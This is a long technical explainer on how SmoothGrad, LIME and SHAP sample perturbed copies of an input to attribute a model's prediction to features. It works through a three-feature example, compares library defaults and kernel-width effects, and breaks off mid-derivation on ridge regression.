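# How SmoothGrad, LIME and SHAP sample the neighbourhood of an input to explain a prediction

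## What it means to explain one prediction by perturbing the input

SmoothGrad, LIME and SHAP explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by running the model on many altered versions of the input and reducing the results to one number per feature. A feature is any part of the input that can vary, such as a table column, a word or a pixel. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method of the same name, and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). All three are still in ordinary use. For instance, *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) benchmarks them with the default settings of standard libraries.

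Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the aim with the example of a doctor using a model that predicts a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, each with a weight. The doctor can then use their knowledge of flu to judge whether these are sensible grounds for the prediction.

The model is a function f that takes d features, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and returns a number, which for a classifier is usually the probability or score of one class. An explanation of f(x) is a list of d numbers, called attributions, each of which should reflect how much one feature of this particular x matters to the prediction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, set up the task this way and point out that there are d unknowns and only one prediction, so infinitely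 many lists fit. Requiring the attributions to add up to the output still leaves d − 1 degrees of freedom, and "matters" has no agreed mathematical definition that would determine the rest. Every method therefore relies on its own assumptions, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of 105 works, argue that no assumption-free method exists.

### The local gradient

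The obvious way to explain a prediction at x is with the local gradient, the vector of partial derivatives (∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂x_d) at x. Each entry is the slope of the output in one feature while the others stay fixed. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) proposed explaining a single classification by the gradient of the predicted probability at the test point. Close enough to x, a smooth f is nearly a linear function with the gradient as its coefficients, and people know how to read the coefficients of a linear function. For a neural network, computing the gradient takes only one backward pass.

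The explanation can depend heavily on what counts as "close enough" to the input. For example, the function x + 0.1 sin(50x) never differs from x by more than 0.1, but its slope, 1 + 5 cos(50x), can change from −4 to 6 within a distance of 0.063. The slope at a single point therefore depends mostly on where that point sits on the ripple.

Smilkov and colleagues found this behaviour in an image classifier. They moved an image along a segment so short that its two ends look identical to a person. The network classified every image along the segment correctly, but the derivatives of the class score with respect to one pixel's red, green and blue values changed a great deal. This evidence comes from one pixel of one image, but *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) gives a more general reason to expect the effect. As a network gets deeper, gradients at neighbouring inputs become less alike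 and come to resemble white noise, although skip connections (shortcuts that carry a signal past a layer) slow this change. Smilkov and colleagues suspect that the fluctuations are meaningless, but grant that a speckled map of pixel gradients might faithfully describe what the network does.

Saturation is a different failure, in which the slope at x is close to zero even though the feature has changed the output a lot over a larger range. Sarpong and Commey give the example 1 − exp(−5x) at x = 1, where the slope is only 0.034 although the output rises by 0.993 between 0 and 1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(u) is u for positive u and 0 otherwise. This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that, so its gradient at x = 2 is exactly 0.

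This also happens in real networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) scaled the pixel intensities of thirty random photographs from zero to full strength and recorded how the Inception image network's top class score changed. For most of the photographs, the score had flattened out by a fifth of full strength. Activations in the intermediate layers flattened too, so the effect does not come only from the softmax, the last step of the network, which turns scores into probabilities. The same problem arises in attribution for language models. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) starts with the example of a ReLU unit whose input is −2, where the gradient is zero although a larger change to the features would switch the unit on.

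Both failures suggest evaluating the model at more than one input, but they differ in how far from x those inputs need to be. Averaging the slope over a few ripple widths is enough to remove the ripple's effect. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, averaging the slope over every point within 0.5 of the input still gives 0, because the output is constant until x drops below 1.

### Adding noise or removing features

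A perturbed copy is an altered version of the input that is also run through the model. The neighbourhood distribution is the probability distribution of these copies after any weighting. Drawing copies widely and giving distant ones little weight is equivalent, on average, to drawing nearby ones more often. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) uses this distribution to compare eight explanation methods. The broadest difference among SmoothGrad, LIME and SHAP is whether they make copies by adding noise or by removing features.

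Adding noise means adding a small random number to each feature, usually drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. All the features change at once, and none is absent.

Removing features takes more apparatus. A mask is a vector of d ones and zeros, with 1 for each feature the copy keeps and 0 for each feature it loses. Most models cannot accept an input with gaps, so something has to fill the place of a removed feature. The filler may be a single value, the baseline, or it may come from a set of data rows, the background data. With a mask z and a baseline b, feature i of the copy is

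zᵢxᵢ + (1 − zᵢ)bᵢ,

which is xᵢ when zᵢ = 1 and bᵢ when zᵢ = 0. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the need for a baseline by appeal to ordinary blame: whoever blames a cause is comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. For image recognition they suggest a black image.

The choice of baseline legitimately changes the attributions. Sarpong and Commey apply Integrated Gradients to the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), where the output is 1. This method, from Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input and multiplies it by the difference between the two. With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets ½, but with (1, 0), x₂ gets everything because it is the only feature that differs from the baseline. Features that already equal the baseline pose a related problem, because removing them changes nothing. *Investigating the fidelity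 of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks for geoscience, describes a sum of cosines at an all-zero input. Every feature adds cos(0) = 1 to the total, yet a method that treats zero as absence assigns each feature an attribution of zero.

With a single baseline there are at most 2^d different copies, which sit at the corners of a box with x at one corner and the baseline at the opposite one. Han and colleagues show that masking can miss what the model does between these corners. If the model contains sin(wx) and wx is a whole multiple of π at the input, the sine is zero whether the feature is kept or removed, so masking the feature doesn't expose the oscillation. Noise with a small σ has the opposite limitation, because almost no copies land near the baseline.

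### Slopes and contributions have different units

A feature's slope is the change in output per unit of that feature, while the effect of removing the feature is a total amount of output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a linear model of an investor's capital after ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums placed in two investments. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so an extra euro adds more to the final capital if it goes into x₂. But if the investor has put 1,000 euros into x₁ and 50 into x₂, then x₁ accounts for 1,050 euros of the final capital and x₂ for 500. So x₂ ranks first by slope and x₁ ranks first by the effect of removal, and both rankings are correct.

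Han and colleagues prove that, for any linear model, methods that add noise return the model's weights, while methods that use masks with a zero baseline return each weight multiplied by its feature's value. They checked this on a linear regression that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 features. Across 100 test cases, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient recovered the weights, while LIME and KernelSHAP (which computes SHAP's attributions by regression) recovered each weight multiplied by its feature's value.

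Some writers use "attribution" only for contributions to the output and call slopes "sensitivities". *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) goes further and calls the gradient and SmoothGrad unsuitable for measuring what individual features add to a prediction. That judgement is fair when the goal is to measure contributions, but it doesn't apply when the goal is to find out what a small change in a feature would do. Contributions don't measure that effect.

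### The steps the methods share

Whatever the method, the work runs in the same order.

1. Choose the features. They need not be the raw inputs, and the grain matters: when Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares, the explanation centred on the main subject only when the squares were large.
2. Draw perturbed copies, by noise or by masks.
3. Run the model on each copy and record its output, or its gradient.
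4. Weight the results, so that some copies count for more than others. Equal weights are a choice too.
5. Summarise the weighted results as one number per feature, either by averaging or by fitting a surrogate model. A surrogate is a simple model, usually linear, that reproduces the black-box model's outputs on the copies as closely as it can; its coefficients serve as the attributions.

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) classify 26 methods that remove features, including LIME and SHAP, by how each method removes a feature, which behaviour of the model it examines and how it summarises each feature's influence. SmoothGrad falls outside this classification because it doesn't remove features.

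SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise to the whole input, computes the gradient at each noisy copy and takes the plain average. LIME, in its original form for text and images, switches off words or image patches at random, weights each copy by its closeness to the input and fits a linear surrogate with few non-zero coefficients. SHAP assigns each feature its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. This value is the change in output when the feature is added to those already present, averaged over every order in which the features could be added.

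The copies are drawn at random, so the explanation is an estimate. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) distinguishes between the explanation LIME computes from a finite sample and its expected explanation over the whole distribution. Using more copies brings the estimate closer to the expected explanation, but doesn't show that the neighbourhood was sensible. In the *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* benchmark, SmoothGrad used 20 noisy copies at σ = 0.1 and LIME used 5,000 copies.

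### A function small enough to work by hand

A model with three features is enough to set the methods against each other:

f(x) = x₁ + 0.1 sin(50x₁) + x₁x₂x₃, at the input x = (1, 2, 3),

with the sine in radians and a baseline of 0 for every removed feature. The first term is an ordinary linear effect. The sine is a fast ripple of height 0.1, and the product is an interaction, which disappears as soon as any one of its three features is 0. At the input,

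f(1, 2, 3) = 1 − 0.026 + 6 = 6.974,

and f(0, 0, 0) = 0.

Three features allow eight masks, but the model returns only three different values on them. The output is 6.974 when all features are kept, 0.974 when x₁ is kept and at least one of the others is removed, and 0 when x₁ is removed. The ripple affects these outputs only through its value at x₁ = 1, which is −0.026. A noisy copy of the input changes x₁ slightly, so the ripple changes too. At (1.05, 1.9, 3.02), for example, the output is 7.154 and the ripple is +0.079.

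The partial derivatives are

∂f/∂x₁ = 1 + 5 cos(50x₁) + x₂x₃ = 1 + 4.82 + 6 = 11.82,

∂f/∂x₂ = x₁x₃ = 3,

∂f/∂x₃ = x₁x₂ = 2.

The local gradient is (11.82, 3, 2), and 4.82 of its first entry comes from a ripple that adds or subtracts at most 0.1 from the output. Differentiating the sine multiplies its height of 0.1 by the factor of 50 inside it, which gives a slope of up to 5. When x₁ moves from 1 to 1.063, the first entry falls to about 2.2. The ripple has little effect over a longer step. Raising x₁ from 1 to 1.5 adds 3.49 to the output, or 6.97 per unit, which is very close to the slope of 7 without the ripple. The gradient at x predicts a rise of 5.91 for the same step.

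Multiplying each slope by its feature's value converts the slopes into units of output, but the results here are 11.82, 6 and 6, which add up to 23.82 rather than the prediction of 6.974. Smoothing away the ripple would still leave 7, 6 and 6. Their total of 19 is too high because the multiplication counts the product term's contribution of 6 three times, once for each feature.

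## Averaging gradients over noisy copies: SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad has two settings, the noise level σ and the number of copies n, and runs in four steps.

1. Choose the output to explain, usually the score of the class that the model predicts for x. Every copy uses the score of this class, even if the model would classify the copy differently.
2. Draw n vectors ε₁, …, εₙ of Gaussian noise at level σ, independently for each feature, and add each one to x.
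3. Compute the gradient of the chosen output at each copy, which takes one backward pass per copy.
4. Average the n gradients entry by entry:

SG(x) = (1/n) [∇f(x + ε₁) + … + ∇f(x + εₙ)].

When the input is an image, the averaged gradient is shown as a picture, and Smilkov and colleagues found that the conversion affects what people see. Handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset are always white, so a positive gradient is evidence for the class and the sign is worth keeping. For ImageNet photographs, absolute values gave clearer pictures, perhaps because the sign depends on the background, since gradients are negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a light ball on a dark one. They also cap the values at the 99th percentile, because a few pixels have far larger gradients than the rest and can otherwise make the map almost entirely black.

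The absolute value should be taken after the gradients are averaged. Suppose a feature's only effect on the output is the ripple 0.1 sin(50x). Its slope varies between −5 and 5, and with enough noise the signed average is close to 0. If the absolute value is taken first, nothing cancels and the average is about 3.2.

### The limit is the gradient of a blurred model

As n grows, the average approaches the expected gradient E[∇f(x + ε)]. To see what this is, define the blurred model

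f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)],

which is the average output over the Gaussian cloud centred on x. Moving x carries the whole cloud along with it, so the slope of the average output equals the average of the slopes:

∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)].

As the number of noisy copies grows, SmoothGrad's average converges to the gradient of a Gaussian-blurred version of the model. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, derive this from the standard rule for differentiating a convolution. They point out that the smoothing kernel, here the Gaussian, determines the limit.

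The identity requires f to be continuous, but f can have kinks. The kinks of a ReLU network take up no volume, so a noisy copy lands on one with probability zero. A decision tree's output, however, has jumps and is flat between them, so its gradient is zero at practically every copy. SmoothGrad therefore returns zero at any σ, even though the blurred output slopes.

The limit is easy to work out for the running example, f(x) = x₁ + 0.1 sin(50x₁) + x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 2, 3). Averaging cos(50x₁) over Gaussian noise multiplies it by exp(−50²σ²/2), or exp(−1250σ²). The noise in x₂ is independent of the noise in x₃, so their product still averages 6. The first entry is therefore

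1 + 4.82 exp(−1250σ²) + 6,

which is 11.82 without noise, 9.93 at σ = 0.02, 7.21 at σ = 0.05 and 7.00 at σ = 0.1. The other two entries stay at 3 and 2 for every σ. At σ = 0.1 the explanation is (7, 3, 2), the gradient of the function without its ripple. The ripple repeats every 0.126, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 wavelengths (σ = 0.05) already removes 96% of its slope.

Gaussian noise shrinks every sine wave steadily as σ rises, but some other kinds of noise do not. One alternative that Zhou, Ma and colleagues include is a rectangular kernel, which is equivalent to uniform noise between −a and a. This noise multiplies the ripple's slope by sin(50a)/(50a). At a = 0.09 that factor is −0.22, so the averaged gradient would include the ripple's slope with the wrong sign.

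Smoothing does little to fix saturation. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the average gradient over many noisy copies approaches the probability that a copy falls below 1, where the slope is 1. This probability is 0.16 at σ = 1, 0.02 at σ = 0.5 and practically zero at σ = 0.1.

### The claim that SmoothGrad does not smooth

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, conclude that SmoothGrad does not make the gradient smooth. They expand the gradient at each noisy copy as a Taylor series around x and then average. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the odd powers cancel. For a function of one feature with derivative g, what remains is

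g(x) + (σ²/2) g″(x) + (σ⁴/8) g⁗(x) + …,

plus a remainder that they bound. The first term is the ordinary gradient and the others contain higher derivatives. Seo and colleagues argue that a smoothing method should show a term for the smoothed gradient, and they find none.

The expansion is right for a smooth model, but the conclusion doesn't follow. No single term represents the smoothing because the whole series is the Taylor expansion of the Gaussian blur. The ripple shows this clearly. Differentiating its slope twice multiplies it by −2500, so the series becomes

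5 cos(50x) × [1 − 1250σ² + (1250σ²)²/2 − …],

and the bracket is the power series of exp(−1250σ²), the same factor as before. The higher derivatives are what cancels the ripple. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* supports this from another direction: its proof limits how fast the expected SmoothGrad explanation can change as x moves, and the limit tightens as σ grows.

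Truncating the series is safe only when σ is small compared with the ripple's wavelength. At σ = 0.02, the first four terms of the bracket sum to 0.604, and the true value is 0.607. At σ = 0.1, the terms grow to about 30,000 in magnitude before shrinking, although the full series sums to only 0.000004.

Piecewise-linear networks are a further problem for the argument. Inside each linear piece, every derivative after the first is zero, so the series predicts that SmoothGrad equals the plain gradient. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, it predicts 0, but with σ = 1 the SmoothGrad average converges to about 0.16 as the number of copies grows. The difference comes entirely from copies on the other side of the kink, which the derivatives at x don't reflect. Seo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that most modern networks are only piecewise differentiable, and they appeal to theorems that networks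 can approximate smooth functions. But functions with similar outputs can have very different slopes. For example, x + 0.1 sin(50x) stays within 0.1 of x, while its slope ranges from −4 to 6. They also ran no experiment on the series, which they consider intractable to compute for a real network.

### The 2017 evidence for the two settings

Smilkov and colleagues state σ as a fraction of the input range, σ/(x_max − x_min), so "10% noise" means σ = 0.1 for pixels between 0 and 1 and σ = 25.5 for pixels between 0 and 255. A single σ works for images because all pixels share one scale. In a table with age in years and income in dollars, a single σ would be too large for age or too small for income, so the columns need rescaling first.

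The SmoothGrad experiments used Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and a small convolutional network trained on MNIST. One experiment tested several noise levels on five photographs of gazelles, averaging the gradients of 50 noisy copies for each map. Noise of 10% to 20% seemed to give the best balance between a sharp map and the structure of the original image, although the ideal level varied from image to image. Averaging over more than 50 copies changed the maps little.

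They acknowledged that they made all these judgements by eye because they had no ground truth to measure against. They also compared SmoothGrad with other methods by eye. In a random sample of 200 images, they found its maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients, with the largest improvement where the object stood against a uniform background. For images with two objects, such as a cat and a dog, they subtracted one class's map from the other's and checked whether each object stood out for its own class.

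A coherent map is easier to read but may still misrepresent the model. The recommended noise levels are best treated as settings that produced good-looking maps for one ImageNet classifier in 2017. Removing the highlighted pixels and retraining the network tests a map more rigorously than judging it by eye.

The advice on n has a similar weakness. In *SAM The Sensitivity of Attribution Methods to Hyperparameters*, Bansal (2020) shows maps made from 50, 200 and 800 samples for a photograph that a ResNet-50 classified as a match stick, and the maps visibly differ. This is again a single image, but it shows that 50 copies are not always enough.

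### How many copies the average needs

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* replaces visual judgement with a bound. Let G be the greatest length the gradient vector can have anywhere. Proposition 1 states that if

n ≥ C (G/t)² ln(d/δ)

for some fixed constant C, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average over n copies lies within distance t of its limit. Halving the tolerance t quadruples the number of copies. The number of features hardly matters: with δ = 0.05, going from 15 features to the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image multiplies the bound by only 2.6. The proposition leaves C unspecified, so it shows how n has to grow but doesn't supply a number to use.

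The noise level does not appear in the bound because G limits the gradient everywhere, so the worst case is the same however widely the copies scatter. The noise level does affect the typical case. In the running example, the first entry of a single copy's gradient has a standard deviation of 2.3 at σ = 0.02 and 3.6 at σ = 0.1. An average of 50 copies at σ = 0.1 therefore has a standard error of 0.5 around the limit of 7.00, and cutting the error to 0.1 would take about 1,260 copies. Strictly, the proposition doesn't cover this example, because the function's product term lets the gradient grow without bound.

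The experiments in the same paper also showed faster convergence at smaller σ. With about 100 or more noisy copies, SmoothGrad agreed closely with C-LIME, a LIME variant that converges to the same limit. The networks had only 10 units per hidden layer and at most 15 input features, so that number may not apply to image classifiers.

A user can check for too small an n, the number of noisy copies, by running SmoothGrad twice with different random seeds. If the two results differ by more than the differences between features that the user wants to interpret, n is too small.

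### Default settings in current software

The default settings differ between libraries, and so does the quantity averaged. In Captum, a PyTorch explanation library, a wrapper called NoiseTunnel runs any attribution method on noisy copies of the input. By default it draws 5 copies with σ = 1.0 in the input's own units. This is 21% of the range for photographs after the usual ImageNet normalisation, which run from −2.12 to 2.64. For pixels between 0 and 1 it is 100% of the range, and the copies are mostly noise. Users would normally wrap Captum's Saliency method, which returns absolute gradients unless they pass abs=False, so the default combination takes the absolute value before averaging.

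The *Saliency Library* from PAIR, a Google research group, defaults to 25 copies and a noise spread of 0.15. Its TensorFlow code, reproduced in Snyk's *How to use the saliency.base.SaliencyMask function in saliency*, multiplies the spread by the difference between the largest and smallest values in each image, so a low-contrast photograph gets less noise than a high-contrast one. By default, the library also squares every gradient before averaging (magnitude=True). MONAI, a library for medical imaging, sums the squares, takes the square root of the sum and then divides by the number of copies, so the values shrink as more copies are used. InterpretDL explains the class probability by default.

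| Library | Copies | Noise level | Default quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum (NoiseTunnel with Saliency) | 5 | 1.0 in input units | mean absolute gradient |
| PAIR | 25 | 15% of the image's own range | mean squared gradient |
| MONAI | 25 | 15% of the image's own range | root of summed squares, divided by n |
| InterpretDL | 50 | noise amount of 0.1 | gradient of the class probability |

These quantities can differ greatly. For the running example at σ = 0.1, the signed average tends to (7, 3, 2) and the mean square to (61.6, 9.1, 4.1). The variance of the gradients, which Captum offers as VarGrad, tends to (12.6, 0.10, 0.05). Almost all of the 12.6 comes from the ripple, which the signed average removes. Anyone who reports a "SmoothGrad" result needs to state σ, its units, n, and whether the gradients kept their signs.

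### When copies leave the valid range or change class

Noise pushes a pixel at the very edge of its range outside that range in half of all copies, however small σ is. A pixel in the middle of the range leaves it in about one in two million copies at 10% noise and about one in 80 at 20%. If pixel values are spread evenly over the range, the expected share of pixels outside it is about 0.8 times the noise fraction, which is 8% at 10% noise and 16% at 20%.

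In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (2024), Zhou, Wang and colleagues made 50 copies of each of 1,000 random ImageNet images and added 20% noise. On average, 12.62% of the pixel values fell outside the valid range, and every image was affected. They attribute the speckle that remains in SmoothGrad maps even after averaging many copies to these values, because no real image contains them.

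Their remedy, AdaptGrad, gives each feature its own noise level. With their recommended confidence setting of 0.95, the rule is

σᵢ = (distance from xᵢ to the nearer end of the range) / 2.24,

which keeps the chance of leaving the range at or below 2.5% for every feature. For evenly spread pixel values, the expected share outside drops from 16% to 1.4%.

As a side effect, the rule gives a pure black or pure white pixel σᵢ = 0, so the method does no smoothing along that feature, and a ripple there would remain. AdaptGrad also uses less noise overall, averaging about 11% of the range when pixel values are evenly spread. A comparison with SmoothGrad at 20% noise therefore changes both the amount of noise and how often values fall out of range, so cleaner maps don't establish that out-of-range values caused the speckle. Two of the four scores that Zhou and colleagues use, sparseness and entropy,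 measure how the map looks rather than how well it matches the model.

The share of noisy copies that change class depends on σ and on the distance r from x to the decision boundary. If the boundary is roughly flat near x, this share is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ exceeds r, which is about 2% when σ is half of r and 16% when σ equals r. The total length of the noise vector is much larger, about σ√d, but only its component towards the boundary determines whether a copy crosses. If the running example were a classifier that answers "yes" when f is above 5, the boundary would be about 0.25 from the input. Fewer than 1% of copies would cross it at σ = 0.1, and about 16% would at σ = 0.25.

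Real decision boundaries curve, so the simplest way to check whether noisy copies cross one is to record the predicted class of every copy. This adds almost no computation, because the model has to run on the copies anyway. Copies near the boundary matter most when the explained output is a probability. In a two-class logistic model, the slope is about 25 times steeper at a probability of 0.5 than at 0.99, so a few borderline copies can dominate the average gradient for a confident prediction.

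### Dropping pixels instead of adding noise

Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2025), in *Sampling Matters in Explanations*, object to adding any noise, arguing that noisy photographs don't resemble natural ones. They instead set randomly chosen pixels to zero and average the absolute gradients over the resulting copies. 1,000 of their copies lay closer to natural images in a ResNet50 network's internal representations than copies with Gaussian noise did. Dropping 60% to 80% of the pixels worked best by their measure.

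That measure is the mutual information between an image and its explanation, or how much knowing one reveals about the other. On 100 ImageNet images, their method scored higher than SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient for every network they tried. But a map that simply copied the photograph would score very well without any reference to the network, so this result is weak evidence of a better explanation. They also argue from theory that the ideal copies come from the distribution of natural images, but copies drawn from it without regard to x would give every image the same explanation.

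They also fine-tuned ResNet50 on images with added noise and altered brightness, and report that this made SmoothGrad's maps worse because the network had learned to ignore the noise. But in 2017 Smilkov and colleagues had reported that training with noise made the maps clearer, and that combining it with SmoothGrad gave the clearest maps. Both groups judged the maps by eye and their training procedures differed, so it remains unclear whether training with noise helps or harms SmoothGrad.

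Dropping pixels also changes what the average measures. In the running example, keeping each feature with probability 0.3 gives an average gradient of (6.49, 0.27, 0.18). The ripple accounts for 4.95 of the first entry, because x₁ is always 0 or 1 and the ripple happens to be steep at both values. The interaction almost vanishes, because x₂ and x₃ are rarely present together.

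## Fitting a linear model to masked copies: LIME for images and text

LIME needs only a model's outputs, so it also works for a decision tree, where SmoothGrad returns zero. Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation as the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g),

where L is the surrogate's error near x and Ω is its complexity. For text and images they use a linear function of the mask, g(z) = w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d, and the error

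L = Σ π(z) [f(x_z) − g(z)]².

The sum runs over the sampled masks, and x_z is the copy that mask z produces. The weight π(z) is the proximity kernel exp(−D²/ν²), where D is the distance between the copy and the input and ν is the kernel width. Ω is zero if the surrogate has at most K non-zero coefficients and infinite otherwise, so it limits the length of the explanation.

Finding the best K features exactly is intractable, so Algorithm 1 in the paper approximates the minimum:

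1. Divide the input into features a person can recognise. For text these are the distinct words, and for images they are superpixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels. The model itself may work on something else, such as word embeddings.
2. Draw N random masks.
3. Build the copy for each mask by deleting the missing words or greying out the missing superpixels, and run the model on it.
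4. Weight each copy with the proximity kernel. The paper suggests cosine distance for text and Euclidean distance for images.
5. Select K features with the Lasso, a linear regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Relaxing the penalty lets features in gradually, until there are K.
6. Refit those K features by weighted least squares. The coefficients are the attributions.

One of the paper's examples is a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, LIME gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. The accuracy alone did not show that the classifier relied on such words. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those are in the atheism class.

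LIME can only find effects that its features can represent. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Sepia is a property of the whole image, so no list of superpixels can explain the label.

### How the software departs from the paper

The sampling rule in the LIME paper draws the number of features to keep uniformly, then picks that many at random. The image software analysed in Garreau and Mardaoui's *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (2021) instead flips a fair coin for each superpixel to decide whether to keep it. With 20 superpixels, about one copy in ten is missing at most one superpixel under the LIME paper's rule, compared with about two in 100,000 under coin flips. Nearly every copy made by coin flips is missing around half the image.

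The documentation of the LIME package gives these defaults:

| Setting | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Distance | cosine | cosine |
| Kernel width | 0.25 | 25 |
| Most features in the explanation | 100,000 | 10 |
| Surrogate | ridge regression | ridge regression |

The two kernel widths are equivalent, because the text code multiplies the cosine distance by 100. Ridge regression adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the error, with λ = 1, which pulls every coefficient towards zero. For images, the default limit is 100,000 features, so the package keeps every superpixel. For text, it fits a linear model to all the words and keeps the ten with the largest coefficients, so the Lasso runs only on request.

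By default, the text version also removes every occurrence of a word at once. For a model that uses word order, the documentation recommends setting `bow=False`. The package then treats each word position separately and replaces each removed word with a placeholder, so the remaining words keep their positions.

### What the kernel width does

The effect of ν has an exact form when D is the Euclidean distance between the mask and a vector of ones. D² is then the number of removed features, and the weight is

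exp(−(number removed)/ν²).

This is a product with one factor per feature: 1 if the feature is kept and exp(−1/ν²) if it is removed. Fair-coin masks with these weights are therefore equivalent to unweighted masks that keep each feature independently with probability

q = 1/(1 + exp(−1/ν²)).

Tan, Tian and Li (2023) derive this result in *GLIME*. The inclusion probability q rises from 0.5 for a very wide kernel to almost 1 for a narrow one. The number of features doesn't affect q, so the kernel width ν determines the share of the input missing from a typical copy. A user who wants 10% missing needs q = 0.9, which corresponds to ν = 0.67.

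Independent masks also make the coefficients easy to interpret. With unlimited copies, no penalty and an intercept in the surrogate, the regression can treat each feature separately, and its coefficient is

E[f | zᵢ = 1] − E[f | zᵢ = 0].

This is the average effect of adding feature i when each of the other features is present with probability q.

In the running example, f(x) = x₁ + 0.1 sin(50x₁) + x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 2, 3) with a baseline of 0, the output on a mask is 0.974z₁ + 6z₁z₂z₃. Adding x₂ raises the output by 6 if x₁ and x₃ are both present, which has probability q², and otherwise has no effect. The coefficients of x₂ and, by symmetry, x₃ are therefore 6q², and that of x₁ is 0.974 + 6q².

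| ν | q | Coefficients of x₁, x₂, x₃ | Surrogate's output at x |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.5 | 2.47, 1.5, 1.5 | 3.97 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 4.18, 3.21, 3.21 | 5.91 |
| 0.25 | 0.9999999 | 6.97, 6, 6 | 6.97 |

The coefficients for ν = 0.25 are the leave-one-out effects, the drops in output when one feature is removed from the full input. All three rows are correct, but they measure different effects. A coefficient measures what a feature adds when about half the others are missing if the kernel is wide, or when none are missing if it is narrow.

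The last column compares the surrogate with the true output of 6.974. With the widest kernel, the surrogate is wrong by 3 at the input it is meant to explain, because it has to fit all eight masks equally well and the product term isn't linear. The narrow kernel fits x almost perfectly, but its intercept is −12, so it predicts −12 when every feature is removed, although the true output is 0.

A mask either keeps x₁ at 1 or sets it to 0, so LIME with masks doesn't approach the local gradient of (11.82, 3, 2) as the kernel width ν shrinks.

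The intercept also affects the result. The paper's formula for the surrogate has no intercept, but the software adds one. Without an intercept, the very wide kernel gives (1.72, 0.75, 0.75).

### The default cosine distance

The package's default image settings don't follow the exact form. The cosine distance between a mask and the vector of ones is 1 − √(1 − s), where s is the share of features removed. Garreau and Mardaoui give the default weight as

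exp(−(1 − √(1 − s))²/(2ν²)).

This weight is no longer a product of one factor per feature, so no single q describes it exactly. It also falls far more slowly as superpixels are removed. At ν = 0.25, a copy missing half its superpixels has a weight of 0.50, and a copy missing one of 20 has a weight of 0.99. With 100 superpixels, removing one more from a half-masked copy lowers its weight by about 3%, close to the effect of q = 0.51. The default image explanation therefore mostly reflects the model's behaviour on half-masked images, even though a width of 0.25 sounds narrow.

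For the running example at ν = 0.25, without the ridge penalty, the cosine weights give (4.26, 3.28, 3.28). The Euclidean weights at the same width gave (6.97, 6, 6).

A kernel width therefore means little unless the distance and the software are also given. DIANNA's *lime_image*, a wrapper around the package, sets the image kernel width to 25. With cosine distance, this gives every copy a weight of at least 0.999, so the kernel has almost no effect. A library from the research project DEEL defaults to Euclidean distance with a width of 45, and its documentation warns that a width poorly matched to the input size can push all the weights close to 0.

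In *BayLIME*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) consider the choice of kernel an unsolved problem. They say the best available strategy is to try several settings and see whether the explanations make sense. This encourages users to pick the explanation they expected. Deciding beforehand what share of the input should be missing seems safer, because that share has a meaning that doesn't depend on the resulting explanation.

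### Why a narrow kernel fails in practice

The row for ν = 0.25 in the running example assumed unlimited copies and no penalty. Tan and colleagues examine Euclidean distance without those assumptions. A copy with one superpixel removed has a weight of exp(−16), or about 10⁻⁷, and one with 10 of 20 removed has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Most copies sampled by fair coin flips have about half their superpixels removed, so their weights are similarly tiny.

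The ridge penalty does not shrink along with the weights. Zhao and colleagues work out the simplest case, a single feature with variance 1 and n copies that all have weight w. Ridge regression with no prior information then multiplies the unpenalised coefficient by

wn/(λ + wn).

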